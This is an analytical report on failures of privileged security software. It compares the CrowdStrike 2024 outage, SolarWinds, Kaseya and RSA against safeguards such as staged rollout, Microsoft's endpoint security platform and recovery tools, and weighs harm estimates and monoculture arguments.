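Microsoft now requires this of companies that make antivirus products for Windows. According to Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025), they must release updates gradually through deployment rings, monitor the results and test their incident response plans. The terms took effect on 1 April 2025, and vendors must meet them to keep the signing rights for their antivirus drivers, according to Microsoft's *Preparing for what's next* (2025). CrowdStrike said in June 2025 that it had met them all.

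David Weston, the Microsoft vice president for operating system security, considers safe deployment the most important precaution, whether a product runs in the kernel or outside it. In CRN's *Microsoft OS Security Exec Is Working With Competitors To Improve Deployment Practices*, he added that deployment rings need a suitable mix of machines. An update that works on a first ring of new laptops in one country may still fail on old servers in another.

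Releasing the file first to a ring of 10,000 varied machines, about one in 850 of those it eventually hit, would almost certainly have been enough to reveal the fault in July 2024. But CrowdStrike would have needed to notice that thousands of sensors had stopped reporting, because a machine stuck in a restart loop can't report its own failure.

Staged rollout would hardly have slowed SUNBURST, because it catches updates that break things, and the SVR had taken great care not to break anything. The backdoor did nothing for about two weeks after installation, and Orion kept working normally for months, so every deployment ring would have looked healthy.

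The Kaseya attack involved no update. A console could in principle stage its commands, for instance by running a new program on five machines before allowing it on the next five hundred. This limit might have interrupted the wiping at Stryker. But REvil could run commands on the VSA server itself and might have switched the limit off, unless Kaseya had enforced it somewhere the server could not reach. Staging would not have helped at RSA, where the thieves only copied data.

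A drawback of staging is that when an update protects against an attack that is already spreading, machines in the later rings go without that protection while they wait. Suppose that a crash and an infection would do equal harm, and that the first ring reliably reveals faults. Waiting an hour is then worthwhile for a machine if the update is more likely to be faulty than the machine is to be infected during that hour by an attack only this update would block. If one update in 10,000 were faulty (an invented figure), an hour's delay would be worthwhile unless more than about one waiting machine in 10,000 would be infected in that time.

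Simultaneous crashes strengthen the case for waiting. An airline can cope with a few broken computers every day, but not with all of them broken on one morning. Waiting might not be the better choice when an attack is spreading by the minute, so vendors have good reason to keep a faster route for emergencies. But somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency, and CrowdStrike had always sent its content files by the fast route.

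### Customers' control over updates

Customers can also delay updates themselves. CrowdStrike let them hold back new sensor versions before the outage, and afterwards it also gave them more control over content files. Sophos lets customers manage updates from its console, and it can turn off a new feature for one customer, one software version or everyone.

A bank that had held every content file for two hours would have avoided the faulty one, because CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes. But a delay works only if other customers install the file first. If every customer waited two hours, they would all discover the fault at the same time. Someone has to set the order in which customers receive the file, and only the vendor is in a position to do that.

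Letting customers choose when to install updates would have done little against SUNBURST, because a customer would have had to delay the update for most of a year to avoid it. It would not have helped at all in the Kaseya case, because the providers that REvil hit were still waiting for a fix that cloud customers, who had no control over their updates, had already received.

Controlling updates also creates work for customers. In May 2026 Microsoft began releasing updates for the part of Defender for Endpoint that detects and investigates intrusions separately from the monthly Windows updates. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026), customers who use Microsoft's automatic service need do nothing, but those who install update packages by hand have to add a new one. An IT department that overlooks the notice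 could end up running an outdated version of this component.

### The Windows endpoint security platform

Microsoft already tried in 2006 to lock other companies out of the Windows kernel completely, and the security industry fought the plan, according to heise online's *Microsoft's Windows kernel*. Symantec and McAfee, then the leading antivirus makers, complained that changes in the upcoming Windows Vista would make their products less effective. European competition regulators were also watching, eWeek's *Microsofts Fathi Responds to Vista Security Concerns* reported.

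According to CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis*, almost all security products before Vista used risky techniques such as altering the kernel's own code, because Windows offered no official way to do the job. Vista and Windows 7 introduced official replacements, which let a driver register with the kernel to be notified of certain events. This was a compromise, since vendors could stop altering the kernel's code but still needed drivers inside the kernel.

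Microsoft tried again after the 2024 outage, this time by consulting its competitors. It met security vendors and officials from the United States and Europe on 10 September 2024. Microsoft's *Taking steps that drive resiliency and security for Windows customers* (2024) lists the difficulties they discussed, including slower performance outside the kernel, protection against tampering, and what information sensors need. Weston told CRN that dozens of vendors then sent in specifications, some hundreds of pages long. Microsoft released a limited preview of the Windows endpoint security platform in mid-2025 and made the platform available to everyone on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026.

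A security product that uses the platform runs in user mode, like any other program. Microsoft's code inside Windows detects events and passes them to the product, which can block them or set rules for handling them. The first release covers files, processes, the registry (the database of settings for Windows and its programs) and the Object Manager, which tracks the resources that programs use. Microsoft says that Windows has recovery mechanisms to restore the system if a product or one of its rules causes trouble during start-up.

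The platform meets several of the requests that Sophos made in 2024, when it listed eight things Windows would need to offer before vendors could give up their drivers. Sophos asked for ways to block access to files and the registry, control processes, inspect and redirect network traffic, stop malicious kernel drivers from loading, and prevent even a machine's administrators from overriding the security product. Microsoft does not list network traffic among the areas that the first release covers, so Sophos may need to keep, for now, the two of its five drivers that handle it.

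Few customers can use the platform yet. Microsoft gave these dates for the first products:

- last quarter of 2026: Bitdefender Antivirus Free and Sophos Endpoint
- first quarter of 2027: CrowdStrike Falcon, ESET Endpoint Protection and a preview version of Microsoft Defender
- first half of 2027: SentinelOne Singularity, Trellix EDRF and TrendAI Vision One

Alex Ionescu, CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, called the platform a way to "augment the kernel-level protection Falcon customers already count on". A company that installs Falcon in 2027 will therefore probably still have CrowdStrike code in its computers' kernels. If the component that reads content files moves to user mode, a repeat of the 2024 mistake should crash only the sensor, but the platform would not stop the same mistake from crashing the whole computer if that component stays in the kernel.

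Microsoft says that a bug in a user-mode antivirus product affects only that product. But Weston pointed out that a program outside the kernel can disable a machine just as easily, for example by deleting a file that Windows needs or by locking up an operation. "Just as easily" seems too strong, because reading from the wrong address, as CrowdStrike's software did, does no harm to Windows in user mode. But he is right that a bad detection rule could still delete a vital file on every machine it reached.

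The security researcher Florian Roth thinks the initiative is mostly cosmetic. BornCity's *Microsoft blocks virus scanners from kernel access* quotes him as saying that most vendors already keep their detection logic in user mode, with only a few components in the kernel, and that CrowdStrike was the exception. If so, CrowdStrike could have avoided the crash by adopting its competitors' design, without help from Microsoft. The platform could still be useful, since the components that other vendors keep in the kernel can also have faults.

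Kernel access was irrelevant to the other three cases. The thieves who broke into RSA never used it, and the attackers who exploited Orion and VSA had all the privileges they needed without it.

### Vendors' objections and Microsoft's reply

Ten days after the outage, Holland (2024), in *The brass tacks of Windows kernel access*, argued that shutting vendors out of the kernel would make security worse almost immediately. Holland founded the security company Field Effect and has written kernel drivers for 25 years. He thinks defenders need at least as much access as an attacker can get, because some attackers will always find a way into the kernel and a product outside it would have almost no chance of detecting them. Earlier in his career, he helped build hacking tools and found that the easiest systems to attack were those that gave security companies the least visibility.

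ThreatDown's *Microsoft might kick security vendors out of the Windows kernel* similarly argues that tools for removing rootkits, malware that hides deep in the operating system, need to go equally deep. Microsoft's platform partly addresses this, because Windows still monitors activity from inside the kernel and passes on what it finds. But a product that relies on the platform gets only the information Microsoft chooses to provide, which an intruder in the kernel might be able to interfere with.

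Holland's second objection is that sending each event from the kernel to a user-mode program and back takes processor time. Apple's Macs already work this way, and he reported that security products on them use a lot of processing power and that the system sometimes fails to deliver important events. He said he was relying on colleagues who know the Mac better. He expected Microsoft to do better than Apple, though Windows produces many more events.

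Holland also counted crashes on his own customers' machines in the first half of 2024. About 20% had crashed at least once, and Microsoft's code had caused more of the kernel crashes than security vendors' code had. This may well be true of everyday crashes, but it is less relevant to the outage, which mattered because so many machines failed together. His count also ended less than three weeks before the outage.

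Restricting access to the kernel also raises concerns about competition, because Microsoft sells its own security product, Defender. Defender had 28.6% of the endpoint security market in 2024 and CrowdStrike had 16.8%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in CRN's *Microsoft Says It Is ‘Committed To Ensuring A Level Playing Field’*. Holland predicted an immediate antitrust fight if Microsoft excluded its competitors from the kernel and left Defender there. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, had warned before the September 2024 meeting that Microsoft would do this. ESET supported changes to Windows only if they did not weaken security, slow products down or limit customers' choice, and said it was "imperative" that security products could still use the kernel.

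Weeks before that meeting, Microsoft had told the *Financial Times* that it had not ruled out blocking all access to the kernel, according to ThreatDown. It later softened its position, telling CRN that under its current policy access "remains available and supported" for vendors that need it. Asked whether the new platform would change that policy, it said only that it had no updates to share. It also said that Defender Antivirus, its free program, uses the same interfaces as competing products, but it did not say the same of Defender for Endpoint, its subscription product. Weston described the new platform as entirely optional and expected vendors to need kernel access in the short and even the medium term.

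While that policy lasts, it largely settles the worry about competition but sacrifices some reliability, since any vendor may keep its driver. Apple, by contrast, gave vendors a year to move to its new interfaces and then removed kernel access for all of them in the next major release, according to Sophos. Microsoft is counting on customers to push vendors to switch. Weston said that many security chiefs wanted to write the platform into their purchasing requirements.

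### Remote repair

ThreatDown was concerned that so many machines had crashed in July 2024, that repairing them was so complicated, and that many organisations could not function without them. It thought the kernel was a lesser problem.

Microsoft released Quick Machine Recovery in August 2025 to address the repair problem. When a Windows 11 machine crashes repeatedly, it restarts in a separate recovery environment and checks Microsoft's update service for a fix. Weston, who led Microsoft's response to the outage, said that this could have deleted CrowdStrike's file remotely. During the outage, some customers had to send people to oil rigs by helicopter to repair machines.

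The feature is on by default only in the Home edition of Windows 11, according to Microsoft. Administrators have to enable it on the Pro and Enterprise editions, which most organisations use. Falcon's customers are mostly organisations, so machines like those that needed this repair in 2024 would not have it unless somebody had turned it on in advance. The feature would not have helped much in the other three cases, because those victims' machines could still start.

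Quick Machine Recovery is itself a privileged update channel. It lets Microsoft change machines that are too damaged to run anything else, and anyone who took control of it could do the same. The risk is probably worth taking, but Microsoft would have to protect Quick Machine Recovery at least as well as the channels whose faulty updates it is meant to repair.

### Repeated builds

Before a vendor can compare separate builds, as SolarWinds now does with three, it has to remove harmless differences between them. Compilers often insert details such as the build time into the finished program, so two builds of the same source code can differ even if nobody has tampered with them. Without these differences, the results should match exactly, and a mismatch means that something interfered with one of the builds. A vendor can also run each build on a fresh machine and delete the machine afterwards,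 so that a tool like SUNSPOT can't remain there until the next build.

SUNSPOT would probably have failed against such a system, since the intruders would have had to alter every environment in the same way. But they had moved through SolarWinds' network for months and could have tried the source code repository instead. A backdoor planted there would have appeared in all three builds, so the builds would have matched. This would still have been harder for the intruders, because a reviewer might have spotted the change.

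The other three cases did not involve altered builds. Kaseya found that its code had not been changed, and the attackers at RSA stole data. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) says the company protects its content files against tampering, but the faulty file was the one it meant to send, so repeating the build would have reproduced the mistake.

### Narrower permissions and a second approval

Tighter permissions, including a block on internet traffic, would have helped most against the Orion compromise. RSA's customers had no permissions to tighten, but tighter limits on RSA's own staff accounts might have slowed the thieves on their way to the servers.

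VSA is harder to restrict because customers buy it to install programs and change settings. A provider could still have kept some machines out of VSA's reach, such as the servers holding clients' backups, and those clients could then have restored their files without paying. Permissions would not have helped with CrowdStrike, because the sensor was only reading its own file.

Limits on a security product can also help an intruder. Microsoft lets customers restrict Defender's high-impact actions on their most critical servers. This can reduce the harm from a mistaken command, but it may also give an attacker who reaches one of those servers more time to work before somebody disconnects the server.

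After the Stryker attack, CISA advised requiring a second administrator to approve drastic commands. This might have stopped the mass wipe at Stryker if the intruders could not create or take over a second administrator account. It would have helped less against REvil, which bypassed VSA's login, and would not have helped against stolen seeds, a compromised build or a vendor's faulty file.

### Keeping secrets with the customer

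If each of RSA's customers had generated its own seeds and loaded them into blank tokens, RSA would have had no customer seeds for a thief to steal. Devices that use public-key cryptography also prevent the theft of login secrets from the customer's own server, because the private key never leaves the device.

However, customers would have had to protect thousands of separate seed stores, and many would have done so less carefully than RSA could. A customer that lost its seeds could not have asked RSA for a copy. Small break-ins might have become more common, but each would have exposed only one organisation.

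The Orion case shows that keeping secrets on customers' own servers helps only if the vendor's software can't expose them. Customers' network passwords were stored on their own Orion servers, not with SolarWinds, but the intruders still got them because SolarWinds' software could read them. Kaseya's on-premises customers also ran their own servers, and REvil broke into those. The CrowdStrike case involved no secret to protect.

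### Rules in the EU and the UK

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 covers most software sold in the EU, including antivirus and network management products. From 11 September 2026, it requires manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Under this rule, Kaseya would not have had to report the flaws DIVD found in April 2021 until attackers used them. The act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Vendors will then have to deliver security fixes without delay, and automatically where appropriate, but let users opt out or postpone them. The act does not require staged rollout. A separate EU directive, NIS2, places security and reporting duties on managed service providers through national law.

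Britain's network security regulations of 2018 cover essential services and some digital ones, such as cloud computing. In November 2025 the government introduced a bill to extend them to larger managed service providers. Earlier that year it published a voluntary code of practice under which software vendors should protect their build environments.

The most specific rule on releasing detection files, the practice that caused the 2024 outage, comes from Microsoft, which competes with the vendors that must follow it. The rule is part of Microsoft's conditions for antivirus makers, and a vendor that fails to meet them can't remain a partner. Neither the EU nor the UK tells vendors how to release these files.

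### What four disasters cannot show

The RSA, SolarWinds, Kaseya and CrowdStrike cases are well known because they went badly wrong, so although they are good evidence of how such failures happen, they are poor evidence of how often. CrowdStrike had sent content files to every sensor at once before July 2024 without causing an outage, and other vendors may have done the same for years. Estimating how much staged rollout reduces the risk would require failure rates for vendors that use it and vendors that don't.

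If all four companies had skipped a particular check, but 95 of every 100 vendors without a disaster had skipped it too, its absence would do little to explain why these four failed and the others did not. The check might still be worth having.

The known cases also leave out attacks that nobody has discovered. FireEye discovered the Orion compromise because it followed up an alert about an employee's phone. A similar backdoor that never reached a company like FireEye might still be in place, so the public record probably overrepresents failures that are easy to notice. Vendors also rarely publish the faults they catch in testing, which would show how often the safeguards work.

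Hindsight makes the safeguards look better than they are, because it is much easier to match a remedy to a failure that investigators have explained than to predict which remedy the next failure will require. The safeguards' drawbacks are also hard to see. If a staged update reaches a hospital six hours late and ransomware gets in first, investigators may blame the ransomware and never ask about the delay.

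These four records also omit the attacks that the same products stopped. Falcon was on all those computers in July 2024 because customers believed it protected them, and an intrusion it blocked the month before would have left little more than a log entry.

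## Measured harm and measured benefit

The harm that privileged software causes is easier to measure than the harm it prevents. The CrowdStrike outage started at a known minute and hit thousands of organisations at once, so outsiders could compare that day with the days around it. A prevented breach has no date to use for such a comparison, and often nobody knows it would have happened.

### Hospitals on 19 July 2024

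Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured disruption at American hospitals by scanning their networks from outside, without asking the hospitals for information. They were already running these scans to detect ransomware attacks, so they had two weeks of readings from before the outage. All the hospitals in the study used Epic, an electronic health record system.

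They ran two kinds of scan:

- Address scans: every three hours, they tried to reach the internet addresses belonging to each hospital and counted how many answered. They recorded a disruption when the count differed from its two-week average by at least two standard deviations, a standard deviation being a measure of how much the count normally varied.
- Record-system scans: every two and a half hours, they contacted the points where health record systems exchange data with other software. If a point did not answer, they counted it as down.

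Scans just after the update detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Address scans alone detected 460 of these, record-system scans alone detected 206, and both detected the other 93.

The record-system scans give the stronger evidence. They found an average of 6 failures a day before the outage, 128 on the day itself, and an average of about 10 a day afterwards. The article doesn't compare the address scans with ordinary days in this way, and a threshold of two standard deviations is not strict. If the counts followed a bell curve, about 2% of hospitals, or roughly 50, would fall that far below their average by chance in any one round of scans. The disruption was clearly large, but the 34% figure is less certain because it depends mostly on the address scans.

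Half of the organisations that the record-system scans flagged were back within about five hours, and a quarter took more than eight. Among the hospitals flagged by the address scans, 321 recovered within six hours and 43 took more than two days. (The article calls these "services", but its percentages work only if they are hospitals.)

Four researchers then tried to identify what each of 1,098 unresponsive services did. They linked 239 directly to patient care, including fetal monitoring, remote viewing of scans, and portals where staff read patients' records. Another 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling, and 58 supported research. The rest, more than half of the total, were either irrelevant to patients, like donation pages, or impossible to identify.

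CrowdStrike called the analysis "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025). The company objected that the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether they ran Windows, had CrowdStrike installed or had suffered downtime. It also said the researchers had not allowed for an unrelated outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*.

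These are fair objections to blaming Falcon for the trouble at any particular hospital, but they are less convincing as an explanation for the whole jump. CrowdStrike could settle much of the argument, because it should know which of these hospitals were customers and when their sensors went offline.

The scans could also miss many failures, because a crashed computer at a nurses' station has no public internet address, and Tully and colleagues acknowledged trouble detecting services in the cloud or behind firewalls. The scans could also overstate the disruption, since a hospital whose outside connection had failed might still have been able to use its records internally. The study did not measure patient outcomes, so it can't show whether anyone was harmed.

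### What the outage cost

The best-known figure for the outage's cost comes from *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024), which Parametrix, a cloud-monitoring and insurance firm, published five days after the outage. The $5.4 billion covers only direct losses to the 500 largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. The Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* describes these losses as lost revenue and increased expenses.

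Parametrix's estimates varied enormously by sector:

- healthcare: $1.94 billion
- banking: $1.15 billion
- airlines: about $860 million, shared by six companies
- manufacturing: $36 million, in a sector of 130 companies

According to Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024), the outage disrupted 124 of the 499 companies. Healthcare and banking took 57% of the loss but accounted for only 20% of revenue.

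The report gives revenues and losses for each sector but not the formula connecting them, so outsiders can't recalculate the figure. Parametrix has live data on about 6,000 technology businesses. On 19 July, 700 of them reported an interruption, compared with about 300 on a normal working day, and they classed 39% of the interruptions as critical, compared with the usual 18%. But technology companies were relatively lightly affected, because many of their cloud machines run Linux. In some earlier outages, more than 1,000 of them reported problems. Parametrix therefore seems to have had its best data on a sector that lost relatively little, while its figures for hospitals and banks probably depend more on the model.

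If Delta lost $500 million, as it claims, and the airline total is right, the other five airlines lost an average of about $72 million each. That is plausible, since they recovered sooner. Parametrix's average of $143 million per airline would then be a poor estimate for any of the six.

The $5.4 billion estimate is probably too low as a total for the outage because it leaves out smaller companies, foreign companies, and losses to the affected companies' customers. Other errors push the estimate up, because part of a company's missing revenue may only have been delayed, as seems to have happened at Stryker in 2026.

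Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the loss, or $540 million to $1.08 billion. It based that share on past studies, not claims. Large companies usually bear the first part of any loss themselves, and their policies often have low limits compared with what an outage can cost. Gorelick (2024) reported two other estimates of insured losses: $300 million to $1 billion from the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and $400 million to $1.5 billion from the analytics firm CyberCube. The three ranges overlap, but the highest figure is five times the lowest. Parametrix sells insurance against outages, so it had a commercial reason to draw attention to a large loss that was mostly uninsured.

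If the insured share is roughly right, the victims bore most of the cost. CrowdStrike's expenses of about $196 million were less than 4% of Parametrix's estimate. A vendor that pays for so little of the damage has less reason to spend money preventing it, although it also risks losing customers.

The costs of the other three cases are harder to estimate. EMC's charge for the RSA breach covered the vendor's costs but not its customers'. The $70 million figure for the Kaseya attack is what REvil demanded, not what it was paid, and it excludes the cost of lost work. In the Orion case, the intruders mostly copied confidential email, and stolen government email has no market price. CrowdStrike's outage has the largest published cost partly because losses from cancelled flights and closed tills are easy to add up, so it did not necessarily do the most harm.

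### How many products have kernel access

Falcon is one of many products that could crash Windows from inside the kernel. In August 2024, the security researcher msuiche (2024) compiled Microsoft's list of minifilters, which are kernel drivers that watch or block access to files. Companies ask Microsoft to assign each minifilter a place in the order in which these drivers handle requests, so the list gives a rough idea of who has code in the kernel. It contained 2,069 drivers from 1,130 companies, and msuiche classed 1,608 of the drivers (78%) as security products.

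The 78% applies only to drivers whose developers asked to filter files, which excludes other Windows kernel drivers, such as many that deal only with network traffic or hardware. The security total is also broad, since it includes 93 drivers for moving little-used files to cheaper storage. Without them, the share would be about 73%. A narrower count, limited to antivirus drivers and those that monitor activity, comes to about 1,150 drivers from 637 vendors.

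This list counts a driver installed on ten machines the same as Falcon's driver. The market is far more concentrated than the list suggests, because Microsoft and CrowdStrike together had about 45% of endpoint security sales in 2024, according to IDC. So although hundreds of companies have software with enough access to crash a Windows machine, very few have it installed widely enough to crash millions.

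### Previously unknown flaws in security products

Attackers also look for flaws in these products. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's threat intelligence group tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The group counts a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available, even if the vendor already knew about it. The VSA flaw that DIVD reported to Kaseya would probably meet that definition.

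Of the 90 zero-days, 43 were in products made for organisations, the highest number Google has recorded. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of those, nearly a quarter of the total. Such products appeal to attackers because they have high privileges and connect to much of the network. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to government espionage groups focused on security appliances and other devices at the edge of a network. The flaws were often basic, such as failing to check input or a user's permissions.

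These are counts of flaws, not victims, so a flaw used against a single ministry counts the same as one used against a thousand companies. Google's total of 21 combines security products with routers and other network equipment. Google can count only what somebody has detected and disclosed, so the rise from 36 enterprise zero-days in 2024 to 43 could reflect more attacks, better detection or both. Google thinks its figure of 14 for edge devices is too low, because most of these devices can't run the software that would reveal an intruder.

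### The Defender flaws of 2026

Between June and early September 2026, a researcher using the name Nightmare Eclipse published three linked exploits for Microsoft Defender. Each let somebody who already had limited access to a machine gain more power over it, and each of the last two got round Microsoft's previous fix:

- RoguePlanet appeared on 9 June, hours after Microsoft's monthly patches, as UT Austin's *The security tool became the attack* (2026) recounted. It depended on the exact timing of two operations, so it did not always work.
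- ShieldBreak followed on 11 August. It reached the same result by a different method, and Microsoft fixed it on 3 September.
- ShieldCrash came out right after the September patches. The published code only reads protected files, though the researcher says that the flaw can give full control, according to SecurityWeek's *New 'ShieldCrash' Zero-Day Exploit Targets Microsoft Defender* (2026).

SecurityWeek dated the first fix to 19 July, but Malwarebytes' *ShieldBreak bypasses Microsoft's patch for earlier Defender flaw* (2026) dated it to 8 July. Depending on the date used, attackers had a public exploit for Defender and customers had no patch for 52 to 63 of the 86 days from 9 June to 3 September. Customers could not have shortened those gaps by installing updates sooner, because Microsoft had not yet released the fixes.

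Microsoft confirmed that ShieldBreak was a real flaw, and two other researchers reproduced it. However, *Microsoft's nemesis drops new zero-day privilege escalation vulnerability*, in Tom's Hardware, reported that an informal test on a freshly patched machine had failed and that Defender already detected the exploit. Detection was only partial protection, because a determined attacker might have disguised the code.

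An intruder would have to get into each machine separately before using one of these flaws, whereas REvil could use a single VSA server to control all of a provider's clients. Still, the flaws can turn a small intrusion into a serious one. According to Malwarebytes, ShieldBreak seemed to work only on machines where Defender was switched on. Malwarebytes sells a competing antivirus product, but it still advised most people to leave Defender on, because turning it off would remove their protection against other threats.

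The series of flaws does not show that Defender is worse than its competitors. The researcher who published them used to work for Microsoft Germany (Kovacs 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity*), and so was perhaps more likely to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. The same researcher also published a flaw in CrowdStrike's sensor. Techzine's *FalconFlank exposes CrowdStrike Falcon privilege flaw* reports that the attack abused a feature that removes malicious macros (small programs embedded in Office documents), and that CrowdStrike advised customers to disable a related setting while it investigated.

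Kovacs reported another Defender exploit later in September, and one more came out in November. The November exploit abused Defender and a Windows logging component to create files with Defender's privileges (Arghire, 2026, *Nightmare Eclipse Drops Windows Zero-Day Exploit 'SignDrop'*). An attacker who can influence what a security product writes or deletes can use its privileges.

Attackers exploited two earlier Microsoft Defender flaws before Microsoft patched them, according to WinCert's *Microsoft Defender hit by actively exploited zero-day flaws*. One could increase an intruder's privileges, and the other could stop Defender from working properly.

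### Evidence that the products prevent breaches

Attackers' efforts to avoid endpoint security are indirect evidence that it hinders them. The SVR's backdoor in Orion checked for security products and waited when it found certain ones. Charrier and colleagues think the lack of endpoint detection on most routers and security appliances makes them an ideal target. However, those devices would attract attackers anyway because many face the internet.

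It is weaker evidence that the products reduce the total number of breaches. An attacker who finds the laptops well guarded may break in through the firewall instead. The owner then sees fewer attacks on laptops and may overestimate how well the product works.

The Kaseya attack comes closest to a test of central patching. Kaseya had already patched its cloud servers and found no compromised customers there. But REvil may have preferred customers' own servers for another reason, and the Orion updates harmed exactly the customers who installed them promptly.

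Insurers are better placed than most to look beyond single cases because they can ask applicants which protections they use and later see who makes a claim. But careful companies tend to buy good security products and also do many other sensible things, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the products.

Companies that buy a security product may also keep better backups, close old accounts and train their staff, so comparing them with other companies can overstate the product's benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 1,000 companies with the product suffer a breach in a year, compared with 40 of every 1,000 without it. The product appears to prevent three-quarters of breaches. But if the buyers' other habits alone would have reduced their breaches to 15 per 1,000, the product prevented only 5 of those 15, or a third.

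Other biases can make a product look worse than it is. Banks and defence contractors buy a lot of protection because they expect attacks, so they may suffer more breaches than a bakery that buys none. Companies with good sensors also discover intrusions that others would miss. FireEye reported a breach in 2020 because it investigated one odd login, while thousands of other organisations with the same backdoor had reported nothing. Comparison is also difficult when an insurer requires a product as a condition of cover, because hardly any of its customers will be without it.

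An experiment would avoid most of these problems, and a vendor could run one with little extra effort during a staged rollout. The vendor could assign machines to the early and late rings at random, then count how many in each ring became infected before the late ring got the update. Both rings would have similar proportions of careful and careless companies, so the difference in infections would show the benefit of getting the update earlier. It would not show the benefit of the whole product, because machines in both rings already have it.

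The July 2024 outage put Falcon out of action on millions of computers, but it is a poor test of how much Falcon protects them. Those computers had crashed, and an attacker can't do much with a computer that won't start.

The attacks these products are meant to stop can do severe damage. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a viewpoint article on the CrowdStrike outage, cites figures showing that when an attack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures, the disruption lasts more than 24 days on average and costs $10 million. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a systematic review, collected cases from several countries. A French hospital had to cancel operations because it could no longer verify which equipment was sterile. Elsewhere, staff lost track of patients when bed monitoring failed. Some of the review's evidence comes from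 social media, so the review is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

### Why one scale does not yet work

The data described here don't allow a direct comparison of harm and benefit. The hospital study counts hours of lost connection, Parametrix estimates losses in dollars, and Google counts flaws. None of these can be subtracted from the number of breaches prevented, which is unknown.

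Even if the number of ransomware attacks Falcon prevented were known, whether they made up for the outage would depend heavily on the unit of harm. If the 759 disrupted hospitals lost an average of 12 hours each, which is a guess, the outage caused about 380 days of disruption in total, as much as 16 ransomware attacks lasting 24 days each. In dollars, Parametrix's estimate of the loss to large healthcare companies equals the cost of about 194 attacks at $10 million each.

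Neither number is reliable. Parametrix's healthcare companies are not the hospitals in the scans, and a ransomware attack usually disables more of a hospital than an unresponsive internet address suggests. Both sums also leave out the extra harm when many hospitals fail on the same day and neighbouring hospitals may be unable to take each other's patients.

Most customers are choosing between products that update instantly and products that wait an hour, or between a sensor with a large kernel driver and one with a small driver, so they don't need a comparison between Falcon and no protection. Waiting an hour could have prevented most of the losses in July 2024 while keeping nearly all the protection Falcon provides. Whether to wait depends on how many infections happen during the hour and how many faulty updates the delay catches.

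Vendors could collect most of the data needed to measure harm and benefit. They can see which machines have received an update, what their sensors have blocked and which faults their tests have caught, although they can't always tell whether a blocked program would have done damage. Hospitals would have to supply data on whether patients had worse outcomes on 19 July 2024 than on an ordinary Friday, because network scans could not show this.

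## Models of shared failure

Mass failures of privileged software are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting. Researchers have used models instead, and the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about how failures are linked.

### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that widespread reliance on Microsoft Windows left many computers vulnerable to the same attack, just as a farmer who plants a single variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease. By one estimate the paper cited, Windows had 94% of the American consumer market.

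They described two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. One hits a target that is unique and indispensable, such as the computers that control flights at an airport. The other spreads as each infected machine attacks the next. A country can guard a few unique targets well if it is willing to pay, but it can't put an expert beside every office computer. Worms (self-spreading programs) such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

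A backup server protects a hospital when the main one burns out, but not against a worm that exploits a flaw in both. Geer and colleagues concluded that only a mix of different systems would limit the damage. A trade association that had long warned about software monopolies published their report, and Geer lost his job at the security consultancy @Stake after it came out, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

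The argument applies even better to privileged software than to operating systems. A worm has to find a way from each machine to the next, and firewalls can stop it, but a vendor's update channel already reaches every customer.

### The case for everyone using the same thing

Dave Aucsmith replied to Geer in *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003) that diversity costs money. An airline standardises its fleet because that makes it cheaper to buy, run and maintain, even though a design defect in one type of aircraft could then ground more of its planes. Bradner (2004) accepted that an organisation running ten unrelated operating systems would have only about a tenth of its machines at risk from any one flaw, but he doubted that anybody could find more than three to choose from.

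Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, later accepted several of these objections. In *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), he still thought monocultures dangerous, but noted that computers running the same software differ in their settings, firewalls and patches. The Storm worm, for example, infected somewhere between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thought experts could secure one system better than ordinary administrators could secure two.

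The US Air Force faced this choice in 2007, when it planned to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. It asked for a workshop on the risks. The resulting report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, which Fred Schneider wrote with Ken Birman, separated three kinds of attack:

- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how somebody set up a machine. A monoculture helps here, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and lock it.
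- Technology attacks exploit flaws in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because every machine has the same flaws.
- Trust attacks exploit the trust that machines on one network place in each other. Diversity makes these worse, because the attacker can pick the weakest kind of machine and move on from there.

The workshop's participants believed configuration attacks were the most common, though they had no data to confirm it, and the report advised the Air Force to go ahead. It predicted that attackers would then switch to technology attacks, and recommended preparing for them with automated diversity, in which each computer randomly rearranges a program's internal layout without changing what the program does. An attack written for one layout then usually fails on another. Birman and Schneider later defended a monoculture combined with automated diversity as a sensible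 policy in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009).

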